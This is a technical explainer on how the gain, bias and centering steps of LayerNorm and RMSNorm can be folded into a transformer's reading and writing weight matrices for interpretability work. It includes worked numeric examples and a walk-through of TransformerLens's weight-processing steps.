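# Folding LayerNorm and RMSNorm parameters into adjacent weight matrices

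## The residual stream and its normalization layers

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. For every token of a text (a word or a piece of one), it keeps a vector of d numbers, and each layer takes that vector as input and adds something to it. Just before each layer, a normalization layer rescales the vector using a few learned parameters. Folding means rewriting a trained transformer so that those parameters are absorbed into the adjacent weight matrices. The rewritten network computes the same function and has fewer separate objects to study. Most people who do this work in mechanistic interpretability, which Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, defines as reverse engineering neural networks from their learned weights down to algorithms a human can follow. That work depends on being able to tell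 what a weight does by looking at it, and an unfolded normalization layer makes this harder than necessary.

### What reads from the stream and what writes to it

Researchers call the vector at each token position the residual stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, present the whole architecture from this point of view. The stream starts as the token's row in an embedding matrix W_E, to which some models add a row of a position matrix W_pos. Each layer then updates it twice. An attention block, made of several heads that work in parallel, brings in information from other positions in the text. A feed-forward block, or MLP, then processes each position separately. Leaving normalization out for the moment:

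x_mid = x + Attention(x and the stream at earlier positions)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

After the last layer, the network multiplies the stream by an unembedding matrix W_U to get one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

Every update to the residual stream is an addition, so the final stream vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of every head and MLP. Multiplication by W_U distributes over this sum, so an analyst can split a logit into one term per component. Ferrando and colleagues write out this decomposition without normalization. In a real model, a normalization layer comes between the final stream and W_U, so the terms add up to the logit only after accounting for that layer's effect.

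Stream vectors here are rows, and matrices multiply them from the right. A stream vector x has shape 1 × d, a matrix W that takes it as input has shape d × m, and xW + b is a row of m numbers. Entry j of the result is the dot product of x with column j of W, plus b_j. Matrices that take the stream as input have d rows, and matrices whose output is added to the stream have d columns.

| Matrix | Where it occurs | Relation to the stream | Shape |
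|---|---|---|---|
| W_E | token embedding | writes | vocabulary × d |
| W_pos | position embedding, in some models | writes | positions × d |
| W_Q, W_K, W_V | attention head | read | d × d_head |
| W_O | attention head | writes | d_head × d |
| W_in | MLP | reads | d × d_mlp |
| W_out | MLP | writes | d_mlp × d |
| W_U | unembedding | reads | d × vocabulary |

A head uses W_Q to compute a query at the current position and W_K to compute a key at that position and every earlier one. It divides the dot products of the query with the keys by √d_head and applies a softmax to get the attention weights. It then uses W_V to compute a value at each of these positions, averages the values with the attention weights, and uses W_O to map the average back to d numbers. An MLP computes g(xW_in + b_in)W_out + b_out, where g is a nonlinear function that acts separately on each of d_mlp numbers, called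 neurons. Many models drop the bias vectors; Ferrando and colleagues give Llama, PaLM and OLMo as examples.

Under the row convention, the input weights of neuron j are *column* j of W_in, and the vector the neuron adds to the stream when active is *row* j of W_out. The papers that introduced LayerNorm and RMSNorm use column vectors and write Wx, so there a neuron's input weights are a row. Transposing the matrix converts one form into the other.

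### Where the normalization sits

The original transformer normalized the stream after each addition. Most later models normalize only the copy of the stream that a block takes in. For an MLP block the two layouts are:

post-norm: x_next = LayerNorm(x + MLP(x))

pre-norm: x_next = x + MLP(LayerNorm(x))

In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) explained why pre-norm is easier to train. They proved, for a simplified model at initialization, that post-norm produces large expected gradients near the output layer, so a large learning rate makes early training unstable. Practitioners had dealt with this with warm-up, which starts with a tiny learning rate and raises it slowly. On a German-to-English translation task, Xiong and colleagues' post-norm model trained with the Adam optimizer reached a BLEU score (a standard measure of translation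 quality) of 8.45 without warm-up and about 34 with it. Pre-norm models trained without warm-up reached results comparable to the higher score. Ferrando and colleagues wrote in 2024 that modern models consistently normalize before each block, although some families have since added normalization layers after a component as well.

The pre-norm layout matters as much for interpreting a model's weights as for training it. In a pre-norm model, the residual stream is a running sum that is never itself normalized. A normalization layer precedes every matrix that reads from the stream, and none follows a matrix that writes to it. A model with L layers has 2L + 1 normalization layers: one before each attention block, one before each MLP, and a final one before W_U. A 12-layer model therefore has 25, each with its own parameters. The W_Q, W_K and W_V of all heads in a layer share a single normalization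 layer.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

*Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) introduced LayerNorm chiefly for recurrent networks and mostly applied it to a layer's summed inputs, after the weight matrix. Pre-norm transformers apply the same function to the residual stream vector, before the weight matrix. For a vector x with d coordinates, LayerNorm has four steps.

1. Centering: compute the mean μ(x) of the coordinates and subtract it from each one.
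2. Division: divide the centered vector by the scale σ(x), the standard deviation of the coordinates of x.
3. Gain: multiply coordinate i by a learned number γ_i.
4. Bias: add a learned number β_i to coordinate i.

In one line, with ⊙ for coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication:

LN(x) = ((x − μ(x)) / σ(x)) ⊙ γ + β,  σ(x) = √(mean of (x_i − μ(x))² + ε)

For example, if d = 4 and x = (9, 3, 3, 1), the mean is 4 and centering gives (5, −1, −1, −3). The squares average 36/4 = 9, so the scale is 3 and division gives (5/3, −1/3, −1/3, −1). Multiplying by γ = (0.6, 3, 3, 1) gives (1, −1, −1, −1), and adding β = (0, 1, 0, 0) gives the output (1, 0, −1, −1). Doubling x doesn't change the output, because the scale doubles too. Adding 10 to every coordinate doesn't change it either, because centering removes the 10.

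The constant ε keeps the denominator above zero when all coordinates of x are equal. Ba and colleagues left it out of their formula, while *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives 10⁻⁶ as an example value. With ε, doubling x changes the output very slightly, which matters only when the coordinates of x hardly vary.

Three of the four steps use only fixed matrices and vectors. Adding β shifts the vector by a constant, and the gain multiplies it by a diagonal matrix with γ on its diagonal. Centering subtracts the mean, which changes with x but is a linear function of it, so one fixed d × d matrix centers every input by removing its component along the all-ones direction, (1, 1, ..., 1)/√d. The remaining step, division by σ(x), rescales every centered vector to length √d (neglecting ε), whatever its original length, which no fixed matrix can do.

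Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed leaving the mean out. Their hypothesis was that LayerNorm works because it makes a layer insensitive to the size of its input, and that its insensitivity to a uniform shift is dispensable. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square of the raw coordinates and then applies a gain:

RMSNorm(x) = (x / σ(x)) ⊙ γ,  σ(x) = √(mean of x_i² + ε)

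RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. For x = (9, 3, 3, 1), the squares average 100/4 = 25, so the scale is 5 and division gives (1.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2). Unlike LayerNorm, RMSNorm does not subtract the mean, so adding 10 to every coordinate changes the result. It also has no bias parameter β. One formula in "Root Mean Square Layer Normalization" by Zhang and Sennrich includes a bias vector, but that is the ordinary bias of the neurons being normalized. In their translation experiment with a recurrent network, a thousand training steps took 665 seconds with LayerNorm and 501 with RMSNorm. Translation quality was about the same, with BLEU scores of 22.6 for LayerNorm and 22.4 for RMSNorm on one test set, and 23.6 and 23.7 on another.

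The GPT-2 models, which much interpretability research uses, have LayerNorm. Ferrando and colleagues give Llama 2 as an example of a language model that uses RMSNorm. Folding takes fewer steps in an RMSNorm model because it has no centering step and no β.

### Why raw weights mislead

Suppose a neuron in the four-dimensional example has the input weights w = (5, 1, 0, 0) in its column of W_in. The gain γ = (0.6, 3, 3, 1) scales each coordinate before w is applied, so the neuron's weights on the centered and divided stream are (0.6 · 5, 3 · 1, 0, 0) = (3, 3, 0, 0). The neuron is equally sensitive to the first two coordinates, though someone looking only at W_in would conclude that it depends mostly on the first.

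If an earlier component adds the vector (1, −1, 0, 0) to the stream, centering doesn't change the vector because its coordinates average zero. Its dot product with the raw column is 5 − 1 = 4, which suggests that the component drives the neuron strongly. With the gain included, the dot product is 3 − 3 = 0, so the component affects the neuron only through the scale σ(x). An analyst who compares output directions with raw input weights to find which components feed which would infer a false connection.

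The bias similarly changes the neuron's threshold. With β = (0, 1, 0, 0), the normalization layer adds β · w = 1 to the neuron's input on every token, so the constant term is b + 1 rather than the b stored in the checkpoint. In attention, the gain enters twice because the query and the key both come from the normalized stream.

Scale is divided arbitrarily between γ and the matrix. Doubling γ_i and β_i and halving row i of W_in leaves the network's output unchanged on every input. (For an attention block, row i of W_Q, W_K and W_V must be halved in every head.) Infinitely many pairs of gain and matrix therefore give the same function, and a checkpoint contains whichever pair training arrived at. Ba and colleagues initialized the gains to 1 and the biases to 0 by default, so at the start of training a raw column of the matrix equals the column scaled by the gains, but the two can differ afterwards.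 Only the product of gain and matrix affects the function, so it makes sense to compute that product once and work with it.

### The comparison with batch normalization

Engineers were folding normalization layers before interpretability researchers had a use for it, in networks with batch normalization, where the result is more complete. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, normalize each coordinate separately, with a mean and variance that they take over a batch of training examples. LayerNorm takes them over the coordinates of a single vector. Once training is over, Ioffe and Szegedy replace the batch statistics with fixed estimates from the training data. Write E_j and Var_j for the fixed mean and variance of coordinate j, and let the layer's input be y = xW + b. Then batch normalization computes

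z_j = c_j y_j + s_j,  c_j = γ_j / √(Var_j + ε),  s_j = β_j − c_j E_j

and c_j and s_j are constants. Substituting y gives z = xW′ + b′, where column j of W′ is c_j times column j of W, and b′_j = c_j b_j + s_j. The appendix of *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020) contains this derivation in the same row-vector form. The normalization layer is gone, and one matrix and one bias do its work. Because batch normalization usually comes after the matrix, it rescales columns; the gain of a pre-norm layer comes before the matrix and rescales rows.

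Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, wanted image-recognition networks to run faster on phones by using 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. They used the word "folded" for this step, and they simulated the folding during training so that rounding would apply to the folded weights, which the phone would use. Rounding error depends on the range of the weights in a matrix, and folding changes that range. Interpretability researchers care about the difference between raw and folded weights for a similar reason, because folding changes the quantities they compute from a matrix. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) lists further benefits, including less data movement, and allows folding into either the preceding or the following linear layer.

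LayerNorm cannot be merged completely in the same way, because the network recomputes σ(x) for every token at inference, just as in training. Ba et al. (2016) noted that layer normalization, unlike batch normalization with expected statistics, is not a reparameterization of the original network. To see why, suppose that, ignoring ε, some matrix A and vector c satisfy LN(x) = xA + c for all x. Since LN(2x) = LN(x), we have 2xA = xA, so xA = 0 for every x. LayerNorm would then return the same vector for every input, which it does not. The same argument applies to RMSNorm.

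Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) also say in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that centering, gain and bias can be folded algebraically into neighbouring layers but the division cannot. To remove the division from GPT-2 models, they replaced σ(x) with a constant. They did this one normalization layer at a time, with further training in between, because removing all the divisions at once broke the models irreparably.

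## 2021: absorbing the gain, the bias and the centering step into the reading weights

Division by σ(x) is the only step of LayerNorm that no fixed matrix can perform. An analyst can move the other three steps into the reading weights, which are the matrices that take the normalized stream as input (W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_in and W_U). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) argues for this in a short appendix passage headed "Handling Layer Normalization". The passage contains no formulas, but the ones in later papers follow from it.

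### The argument in the appendix

Elhage and colleagues studied small transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. They ignored layer normalization in the main text, saying that it merges into the adjacent weights "up to a variable scaling". In the appendix, they explain that centering, gain and bias together make up one fixed affine transformation (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), which one can multiply into the next weight matrix. The remaining step is the division, which they call normalizing by variance, though the divisor is the standard deviation. It scales the whole vector by a single number, which can be moved anywhere in a chain of matrix products without changing the result.

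They wanted this result because they analyzed a model as a sum of paths. A path is one route from an input token to the logits, for instance from the embedding through a head in layer 1 and a head in layer 2 to W_U. After folding, each path is a product of fixed matrices (and attention weights), and the leftover division reweights all paths that pass through the same normalization layer. One drawback they named is that paths through different sets of layers are no longer easy to compare. They suggested that it might be worth training transformers with batch normalization, which folds completely, to avoid this problem.

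The passage also gives a shortcut for the first attention layer, which is to normalize every vector of the embedding matrix once and then ignore the normalization layer. This works because Elhage and colleagues' models add position information to the inputs of W_Q and W_K rather than to the stream. The stream vector entering the first layer is then exactly a row of W_E, and σ(x) takes one value per vocabulary item. In a model that adds W_pos to the stream, such as GPT-2, the scale at the first layer also depends on the position, so a token has no single normalized embedding.

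In this passage, Elhage and colleagues leave out bias vectors, since an extra stream dimension that always equals one can simulate them. They do not measure how much the scale varies from token to token, or specify the order in which the centering and the gain must enter the matrix, which is easy to get wrong.

### LayerNorm as a sum, in BERT

Three months earlier, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, had used the same linearity for a different purpose. They studied BERT and RoBERTa, models that learn to fill in masked words and that normalize after each block. The input to such a LayerNorm is a sum y = y_1 + y_2 + ..., with one term for each token that attention draws on and one for the residual connection. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so LayerNorm splits as well:

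LN(y) = Σ_j g(y_j) + β,  g(y_j) = ((y_j − μ(y_j)) / σ(y)) ⊙ γ

Each term has its own mean, but all terms share the scale σ(y) of the whole sum. The identity is exact because σ(y) is the value the model computed on that input. Ferrando and colleagues later summarized this by saying that LayerNorm is an affine map if σ is treated as a constant. Holding σ constant when the input changes is a further approximation, which neither this identity nor folding requires.

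Kobayashi and colleagues used the split to measure the context-mixing ratio, the share of a block's output that comes from other tokens rather than from the token itself. In the 12-layer BERT-base, the ratio averaged 97.1% when computed from attention weights alone, 22.3% with the residual connection included, and 18.8% with LayerNorm included as well. Since σ(y) divides both parts of the ratio, it cancels, so the drop from including LayerNorm can come only from the gain and the centering. They attributed it to the gain, which seems to shrink what attention adds relative to what the residual connection carries. In RoBERTa-large, including LayerNorm barely changed the ratio, from 19.8% to 19.7%.

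They left β out because it belongs to neither part. *DecompX* (2023), a later method for tracing predictions back to tokens, added β back using a separate procedure for decomposing biases. Neither method folds parameters into the weights. The gain remains inside g, and the analyst has to run the model on a text to get the terms.

### Folding the gain and the bias

Write x̂ = (x − μ(x))/σ(x) for the stream vector after centering and division. The output of LayerNorm is then x̂ diag(γ) + β, with diag(γ) for the diagonal matrix of gains. A component with reading weights W and bias b computes

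LN(x)W + b = (x̂ diag(γ) + β)W + b = x̂ (diag(γ)W) + (b + βW)

so the effective weights and bias are

W_eff = diag(γ)W,  b_eff = b + βW

Left-multiplying W by diag(γ) multiplies row i of W by γ_i, so in practice one scales the rows without forming a d × d matrix. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) gives the derivation for a matrix with any number of output columns, which covers both attention heads and MLPs. After folding, the normalization layer must no longer apply γ and β, or the network will apply them twice.

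A single neuron in a four-dimensional stream shows the arithmetic. Let

x = (3, 1, −1, 1), γ = (2, 1, 0.5, 1), β = (0.1, 0, 0, −0.1), w = (1, 2, −1, 0), b = 0.5

where w is the neuron's column of W_in, and ignore ε. The mean of x is 1, so centering gives (2, 0, −2, 0). The squares average 2, so σ(x) = √2 ≈ 1.414 and x̂ = (1.414, 0, −1.414, 0). The original model multiplies by γ, which gives (2.828, 0, −0.707, 0), and adds β, which gives (2.928, 0, −0.707, −0.1). The dot product with w is 3.636, and adding b gives 4.136.

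In the folded model, w_eff = (2 · 1, 1 · 2, 0.5 · (−1), 1 · 0) = (2, 2, −0.5, 0), and b_eff = 0.5 + 0.1 · 1 = 0.6. The dot product of x̂ with w_eff is 3.536, and adding 0.6 gives 4.136 again.

### Centering as a projection

The vector x̂ in this calculation has already lost its mean. To absorb that step as well, write **1** for a column of d ones. Then x**1** is the sum of the coordinates of x, the mean is x**1**/d, and subtracting it from every coordinate gives

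x − (x**1**/d)**1**ᵀ = x(I − **11**ᵀ/d) = xP

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) goes through the same steps for row vectors. For d = 4, the matrix P has 3/4 on the diagonal and −1/4 everywhere else. Ferrando and colleagues describe the operation geometrically, as a projection onto the hyperplane perpendicular to (1, 1, ..., 1). Vectors in that hyperplane have coordinates that sum to zero. P leaves them alone, and it sends the all-ones direction to zero.

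Substituting xP for the centered vector gives the whole reading step in one line:

LN(x)W + b = (1/σ(x)) · x · P diag(γ)W + (b + βW)

P now stands between x and the weights, and matrix multiplication allows it to go with either. Grouped with x, it centers the stream vector, as the original network does. Grouped with diag(γ)W, it centers the weights. Multiplying a matrix by P from the left subtracts from each entry the mean of that entry's column, so each column of P diag(γ)W sums to zero over the d stream coordinates. From here on W_eff includes this step:

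W_eff = P diag(γ)W

In the example, the entries of (2, 2, −0.5, 0) average 0.875, and subtracting this gives (1.125, 1.125, −1.375, −0.875). The dot product with x̂ is still 3.536, because x̂ sums to zero and so adding a constant to every weight doesn't change the product. The centered weights also give the same result with the raw stream vector x, without centering it. The product is x · w_eff = 3.375 + 1.125 + 1.375 − 0.875 = 5, and 5/√2 = 3.536. With the uncentered weights, the product with raw x would be 8.5, or 6.010 after dividing by √2.

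That difference matters when an analyst splits the stream into contributions. Suppose x is the sum of the outputs of two earlier components, (1, 1, −1, −1) and (2, 0, 0, 2). Their dot products with the uncentered weights (2, 2, −0.5, 0) are 4.5 and 4, so they look about equally important to the neuron. With the centered weights, the dot products are 4.5 and 0.5. The output (2, 0, 0, 2) has mean 1, and 3.5 of its apparent contribution of 4 came from the all-ones direction, which LayerNorm removes. An analyst can avoid the error by centering either the weights or each contribution, but the weights need centering only once for all inputs. Researchers usually also center the matrices that write to the stream, which is a separate step.

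Centering also makes the weights unique, which folding the gain alone does not. Suppose two pairs (w, b) and (w′, b′) give the neuron the same input for every possible normalized vector x̂. Since −x̂ is possible whenever x̂ is, b = b′. The difference w − w′ is then perpendicular to every vector that sums to zero, so it is a multiple of (1, 1, ..., 1). If both columns sum to zero, that multiple is zero and the columns are identical. The centered column is also the shortest of the equivalent ones. In the example, centering reduces the squared length from 8.25 to 5.1875, so 37% of it lay along a direction that cannot affect the neuron. Norms and cosine similarities that include this part do not depend only on the network's function.

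Elhage and colleagues say that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that one could rotate it, along with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behavior. An unfolded LayerNorm interferes with this because its gain acts on individual coordinates, and a rotated diagonal matrix is usually no longer diagonal. In the folded and centered model, the only operation left on the stream is division by σ(x), which depends only on the length of xP. Rotations that keep the all-ones direction fixed do not change that length, so the claim holds exactly for them.

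### The order of the two operations

In the formula, diag(γ) is between P and W, so W has to be multiplied by the gains before it is centered. Centering w first gives (0.5, 1.5, −1.5, −0.5), and multiplying by γ then gives (1, 1.5, −0.75, −0.5). The dot product of this vector with x̂ is 2.475 instead of the correct 3.536.

| Neuron | Weights | Constant | Weight term | Total input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
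| Original, with γ and β in the normalization layer | (1, 2, −1, 0) | 0.5, and 0.1 from β | 3.536 | 4.136 |
| Gain and bias folded | (2, 2, −0.5, 0) | 0.6 | 3.536 | 4.136 |
| Folded, then centered | (1.125, 1.125, −1.375, −0.875) | 0.6 | 3.536 | 4.136 |
| Centered, then folded (wrong) | (1, 1.5, −0.75, −0.5) | 0.6 | 2.475 | 3.075 |

Centering w, whose mean is 0.5 here, preserves its dot product with a vector only if that vector sums to zero. The vector x̂ does, but w is multiplied by x̂ ⊙ γ, which in general does not. Centering w therefore subtracts 0.5 times the sum of x̂ ⊙ γ. That sum is 2.121, so the output falls by 1.061, from 3.536 to 2.475. Centering again after applying the gain does not restore the lost amount.

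If all the gains are equal, x̂ ⊙ γ sums to zero and both orders give the same answer. Normalization layers usually start training with every gain at 1, so tests on a freshly initialized model will not reveal the mistake. Comparing a trained model's logits before and after folding will reveal it, since correct folding changes them only by rounding error.

Switching between row and column vectors can lead to the same mistake, because transposing a product reverses its order. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) writes LayerNorm as Lu/σ(u) + β for a column vector u, with L = diag(γ)P. This is correct because the rightmost matrix acts first on a column. Ferrando and colleagues write zL + β for a row vector z, and there L has to be P diag(γ). Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, shows the change of side explicitly, writing LayerNorm with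 diag(γ) to the left of the projection and the folded reading matrix with the projection on the left. Papers that store a neuron's weights as a row, such as *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), put diag(γ) on the right of W_in and subtract the mean of each row, which is the same operation. In any notation, the mean is over the d stream coordinates. Subtracting a mean along the other axis (over neurons, or over the coordinates of a query) would change what the network computes.

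### Where each normalization layer goes

A normalization layer's parameters have to go into every matrix that takes its output as input.

| Normalization layer | Matrices that absorb γ and the centering | Bias vectors that absorb β |
|---|---|---|
| Before attention | W_Q, W_K and W_V of every head in the layer | b_Q, b_K, b_V |
| Before the MLP | W_in, and the gate matrix if there is one | b_in, and the gate's bias |
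| Final | W_U | b_U |

In GPT-2 small, which has 12 heads per layer, folding merges each attention norm's parameters into 36 matrices. The model's 25 normalization layers have 1,536 parameters each, so folding removes 38,400 separate parameters.

Some MLPs have a gate, a second matrix W_gate whose output passes through the nonlinearity and then multiplies the output of W_in coordinate by coordinate. Both matrices take the normalized stream as input, so the gain must be folded into both before it is deleted from the normalization layer. If it were folded into W_in alone, the gate would get the wrong input. Likewise, if a model runs attention and the MLP in parallel and the two share one normalization layer, its gain goes into the reading weights of both.

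W_O does not appear in the table because its input is an average of value vectors, with no normalization layer in between. The gain still affects a head's overall behavior through W_V. The matrix P diag(γ)W_V W_O carries a stream vector to the head's output, and P diag(γ)W_Q W_Kᵀ diag(γ)P scores a query position against a key position, with the gain on both sides. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), a study of the image-and-text model CLIP, absorbs the attention norm's γ and β into the query, key and value weights and then subtracts the mean from each column. The folding code in TransformerLens, an open-source interpretability library, also collects a layer's query, key and value weights, along with their three biases and the attention norm's two parameter vectors, according to the documentation page *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*.

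The bias β adds βW_K to every key vector. For a given query, this shifts all the attention scores by the same amount, which does not change the softmax output. The attention pattern is therefore unaffected, at least in models that do not rotate keys by position after adding the bias. In the queries, βW_Q adds a preference for certain keys that is the same at every query position. In the values, βW_V adds a constant to the head's output whatever the head attends to, because the attention weights sum to 1.

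Many models have no bias on the unembedding, so folding has to create one, b_U = βW_U. Each entry of b_U is the fixed amount that the final normalization layer adds to one token's logit on every input. These amounts are hard to see in the raw checkpoint, which stores β as d numbers with no obvious connection to any token.

### Folding unties the unembedding

Some language models, including GPT-2, set W_U = W_Eᵀ, so a token's column in the unembedding is the same vector as its row in the embedding. Folding the final norm breaks this equality because the effective unembedding becomes P diag(γ)W_Eᵀ, while the embedding, which has no normalization layer before it, is unchanged.

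Suppose the vector w = (1, 2, −1, 0) from the example is a token's shared vector and γ belongs to the final norm. The token's embedding remains (1, 2, −1, 0), but its effective unembedding is (1.125, 1.125, −1.375, −0.875). The cosine similarity between the two is 0.85, compared with 1 in the raw checkpoint. Because the final norm changes the direction that W_U responds to, an analyst who studies the raw matrix of a tied model would wrongly conclude that the network represents a token identically at input and output.

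When the embedding and unembedding share a matrix, folding code has to copy it first, because editing it in place would also rescale the embeddings and change the residual stream that every later layer receives. For GPT-2 small, the copy adds 50,257 × 768 (about 39 million) parameters to a model of 124 million. Researchers commonly center W_U along its other axis as well, over the vocabulary, because of the softmax rather than LayerNorm.

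### The one scalar that remains

After folding and centering, a component's input is

x W_eff / σ(x) + b_eff

and nothing of the normalization layer survives except division by σ(x). TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/layer_norm_pre.py* (2026) shows the code of the layer that the library keeps in place after folding. It has no gain or bias and only centers and normalizes. There is one scale for each token position at each normalization layer.

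Dividing by the scale does not change a vector's direction, so *From Weights to Concepts* can omit the scale when it studies the directions that attention heads respond to. The scale also does not affect comparisons between contributions to one neuron at one position, because it divides them all by the same number. In the example, the two earlier components contributed 4.5 and 0.5 to the undivided total of 5. Dividing by √2 gives 3.182 and 0.354, and the ratio is still nine to one. Wang makes the same point about his map of connections between components, where the scale changes all inputs to a given component by the same factor and so does not change their ranking.

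The ranking holds for the weight term only. The constant b_eff does not shrink when σ(x) grows, so the scale changes the size of the weight term relative to the constant. If another component adds (2, −2, 0, 0) to x, it has no direct effect on the neuron, because the dot product of this vector with the centered weights is 0. But the stream becomes (5, −1, −1, 1), its scale rises from √2 to √6, and the weight term falls from 5/√2 = 3.536 to 5/√6 = 2.041. With the constant 0.6, the neuron's input drops from 4.136 to 2.641. Inspecting the neuron's effective weights would not reveal this drop, because it depends on everything else in the stream.

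Comparisons between token positions are less safe. An attention head compares keys from many positions, and each key is divided by the scale at its own position. Ignoring biases, suppose a query has undivided scores of 6 and 5 with two earlier tokens whose scales are 3 and 2. After division the scores are proportional to 2 and 2.5, so the head attends more to the second token, even though its undivided score was lower. The query's own scale divides all of its scores equally, which makes the attention pattern sharper or flatter but does not reorder it.

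The scalars multiply across layers, so a path through heads in two layers and then the unembedding includes three factors of 1/σ, while a path through one head includes two. Elhage and colleagues had this in mind when they wrote that one can't simply compare the importance of virtual attention heads (two heads in sequence, combined by multiplying their matrices) from different layers. Wang describes the same limit as a multiplicative uncertainty at every step of a chain, whose size depends on how widely σ(x) varies. A strong product of effective weights therefore shows that a connection is possible, but its strength on a particular text also depends on scales that can only be found by running the model.

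## 2022: centering the writing weights and the unembedding

In 2022 Neel Nanda implemented the algebra of the 2021 appendix in TransformerLens, a library formerly called EasyTransformer that gives access to the weights and internal activations of open language models. The tutorial *How to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* loads GPT-2 small with a single call that sets no processing options. By default, that call folds the gain and bias of every normalization layer into the reading weights. It then centers the weights that write to the stream, centers the unembedding over the vocabulary, and moves the bias vectors of the attention values into one bias per layer. An optional last step rewrites the matrices of each attention head. None of these steps changes the probabilities that GPT-2 gives to the next token, apart from rounding error.

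### The steps in order

The steps, their order and their option names appear in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/*, a listing of the library's source code from January 2025.

| Step | Option name | Parameters that change | Mean that the code subtracts | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fold_ln | W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_in, W_U and their biases | from each column, its mean over the d stream coordinates (after folding the gain and bias) | on |
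| 2 | center_writing_weights | W_E, W_pos, W_O, W_out, b_O, b_out | from each row, its mean over the d stream coordinates | on |
| 3 | center_unembed | W_U, b_U | from each row of W_U, its mean over the vocabulary; from b_U, the mean of its entries | on |
| 4 | fold_value_biases | b_V, b_O | none | on |
| 5 | refactor_factored_attn_matrices | W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_O and their biases | none | off |

A second loading function, from_pretrained_no_processing, turns off all five. The newer 2026 loader also leaves the weights raw until the user asks for processing, according to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*.

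In step 1, the code folds the normalization layer's bias before its gain, because the formula b_eff = b + βW uses the raw matrix W, and folding the gain overwrites it. For the neuron of the previous section, with w = (1, 2, −1, 0), β = (0.1, 0, 0, −0.1) and b = 0.5, the correct constant is 0.6. Folding the gain first would give β · (2, 2, −0.5, 0) = 0.2 and a constant of 0.7.

Steps 1 and 2 both average over the stream coordinates, which run down the columns of a reading matrix and along the rows of a writing matrix. These are easy to mix up in code. The line that centers W_O correctly averages over the stream, but the comment beside it wrongly gives the matrix's axes as head, stream, head dimension. Elsewhere the same file gives the correct order, which is head, head dimension, stream.

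One group of models also needs centering along a third direction, over the MLP neurons. Nanda trained some small models with the SoLU activation function, and their MLPs apply a LayerNorm to the neuron activations before W_out. W_out therefore takes normalized activations as input and also writes to the stream. Step 1 subtracts from each column of W_out its mean over the neurons, and step 2 then subtracts from each row its mean over the stream. An ordinary MLP has no normalization layer before W_out, so subtracting the mean over the neurons would change the network's output.

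For MLPs with a gate, the January 2025 code multiplies both W_in and W_gate by the gains but centers only W_in. The output is still correct because the remaining normalization layer centers the residual stream. But in a LayerNorm model, the norms and cosine similarities of the gate weights would still reflect a component of those weights that cannot affect the gate.

### Why the mean of a writing row can go

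If a LayerNorm precedes every matrix that takes the stream as input, adding the same number to all coordinates of a stream vector has no effect downstream. The part of a component's output along (1, 1, ..., 1) can therefore have any size, and the simplest choice is zero.

Take an MLP with activations z, a row of d_mlp numbers. Its output is zW_out + b_out. Let m_i be the mean of row i of W_out and m_b the mean of b_out. Subtracting these means changes the output by

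−(z_1 m_1 + z_2 m_2 + ... + m_b) · (1, 1, ..., 1)

The number in parentheses depends on z, so it varies by token, but the change is always along the all-ones direction. In matrix form, the step replaces W_out with W_out P and b_out with b_out P, where P is the projection I − **11**ᵀ/d from the previous section. P goes on the right of writing matrices and on the left of reading matrices.

As an example, let d = 4 and let the MLP have two neurons with output rows (3, 1, −1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 2), and b_out = (1, 0, 0, 1). The three means are 1, 1 and 0.5. With activations z = (1, 2), the original MLP writes

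(3, 1, −1, 1) + 2 · (2, 0, 0, 2) + (1, 0, 0, 1) = (8, 1, −1, 6)

The centered rows are (2, 0, −2, 0) and (1, −1, −1, 1), the centered bias is (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5), and the MLP writes (4.5, −2.5, −4.5, 2.5). Each coordinate of this output is 3.5 lower than before centering, where 3.5 = 1 · 1 + 2 · 1 + 0.5.

The same holds for the whole network. The stream starts as a row of W_E plus a row of W_pos, so with centered embeddings it starts as xP instead of x. LayerNorm gives the same result for xP as for x, so the first attention block computes the same attention weights and averaged values. Its output matrix is now W_O P and its bias b_O P, so it adds the original output times P, and the stream after the block is again the original stream times P. The same argument applies to each later block, so the processed model's stream is xP at every point up to the final normalization layer, and W_U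 receives the same input as before. In GPT-2 small, the step subtracts about 97,000 means, one for each row of the four kinds of writing matrix and one for each of the 24 bias vectors.

### What centering the writers changes

Centering changes the stream vectors without changing the model's output. The stream is x in the raw model and xP after default loading. For x = (3, 1, −1, 1), xP is (2, 0, −2, 0), and the length falls from 3.46 to 2.83. Cosine similarities also change, from 0.82 to 0.71 for the two output rows in the example. A linear classifier trained on one set of vectors can give different answers on the other, because its weights may have a component along the all-ones direction. Adding a vector to the stream has the same effect on later layers in either form, since they ignore the all-ones component.

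Centering the writing weights makes the length of a stream vector easier to interpret. The squared length of xP is the sum of (x_i − μ)², which is d · σ(x)², so a processed stream vector has length √d · σ(x) (neglecting ε). In the example, this length is √4 · √2 ≈ 2.83. In the raw model, the length also depends on the mean, which no component uses. According to TransformerLens, centering gives the stream "a meaningful zero", so analyses of stream norms should use processed weights.

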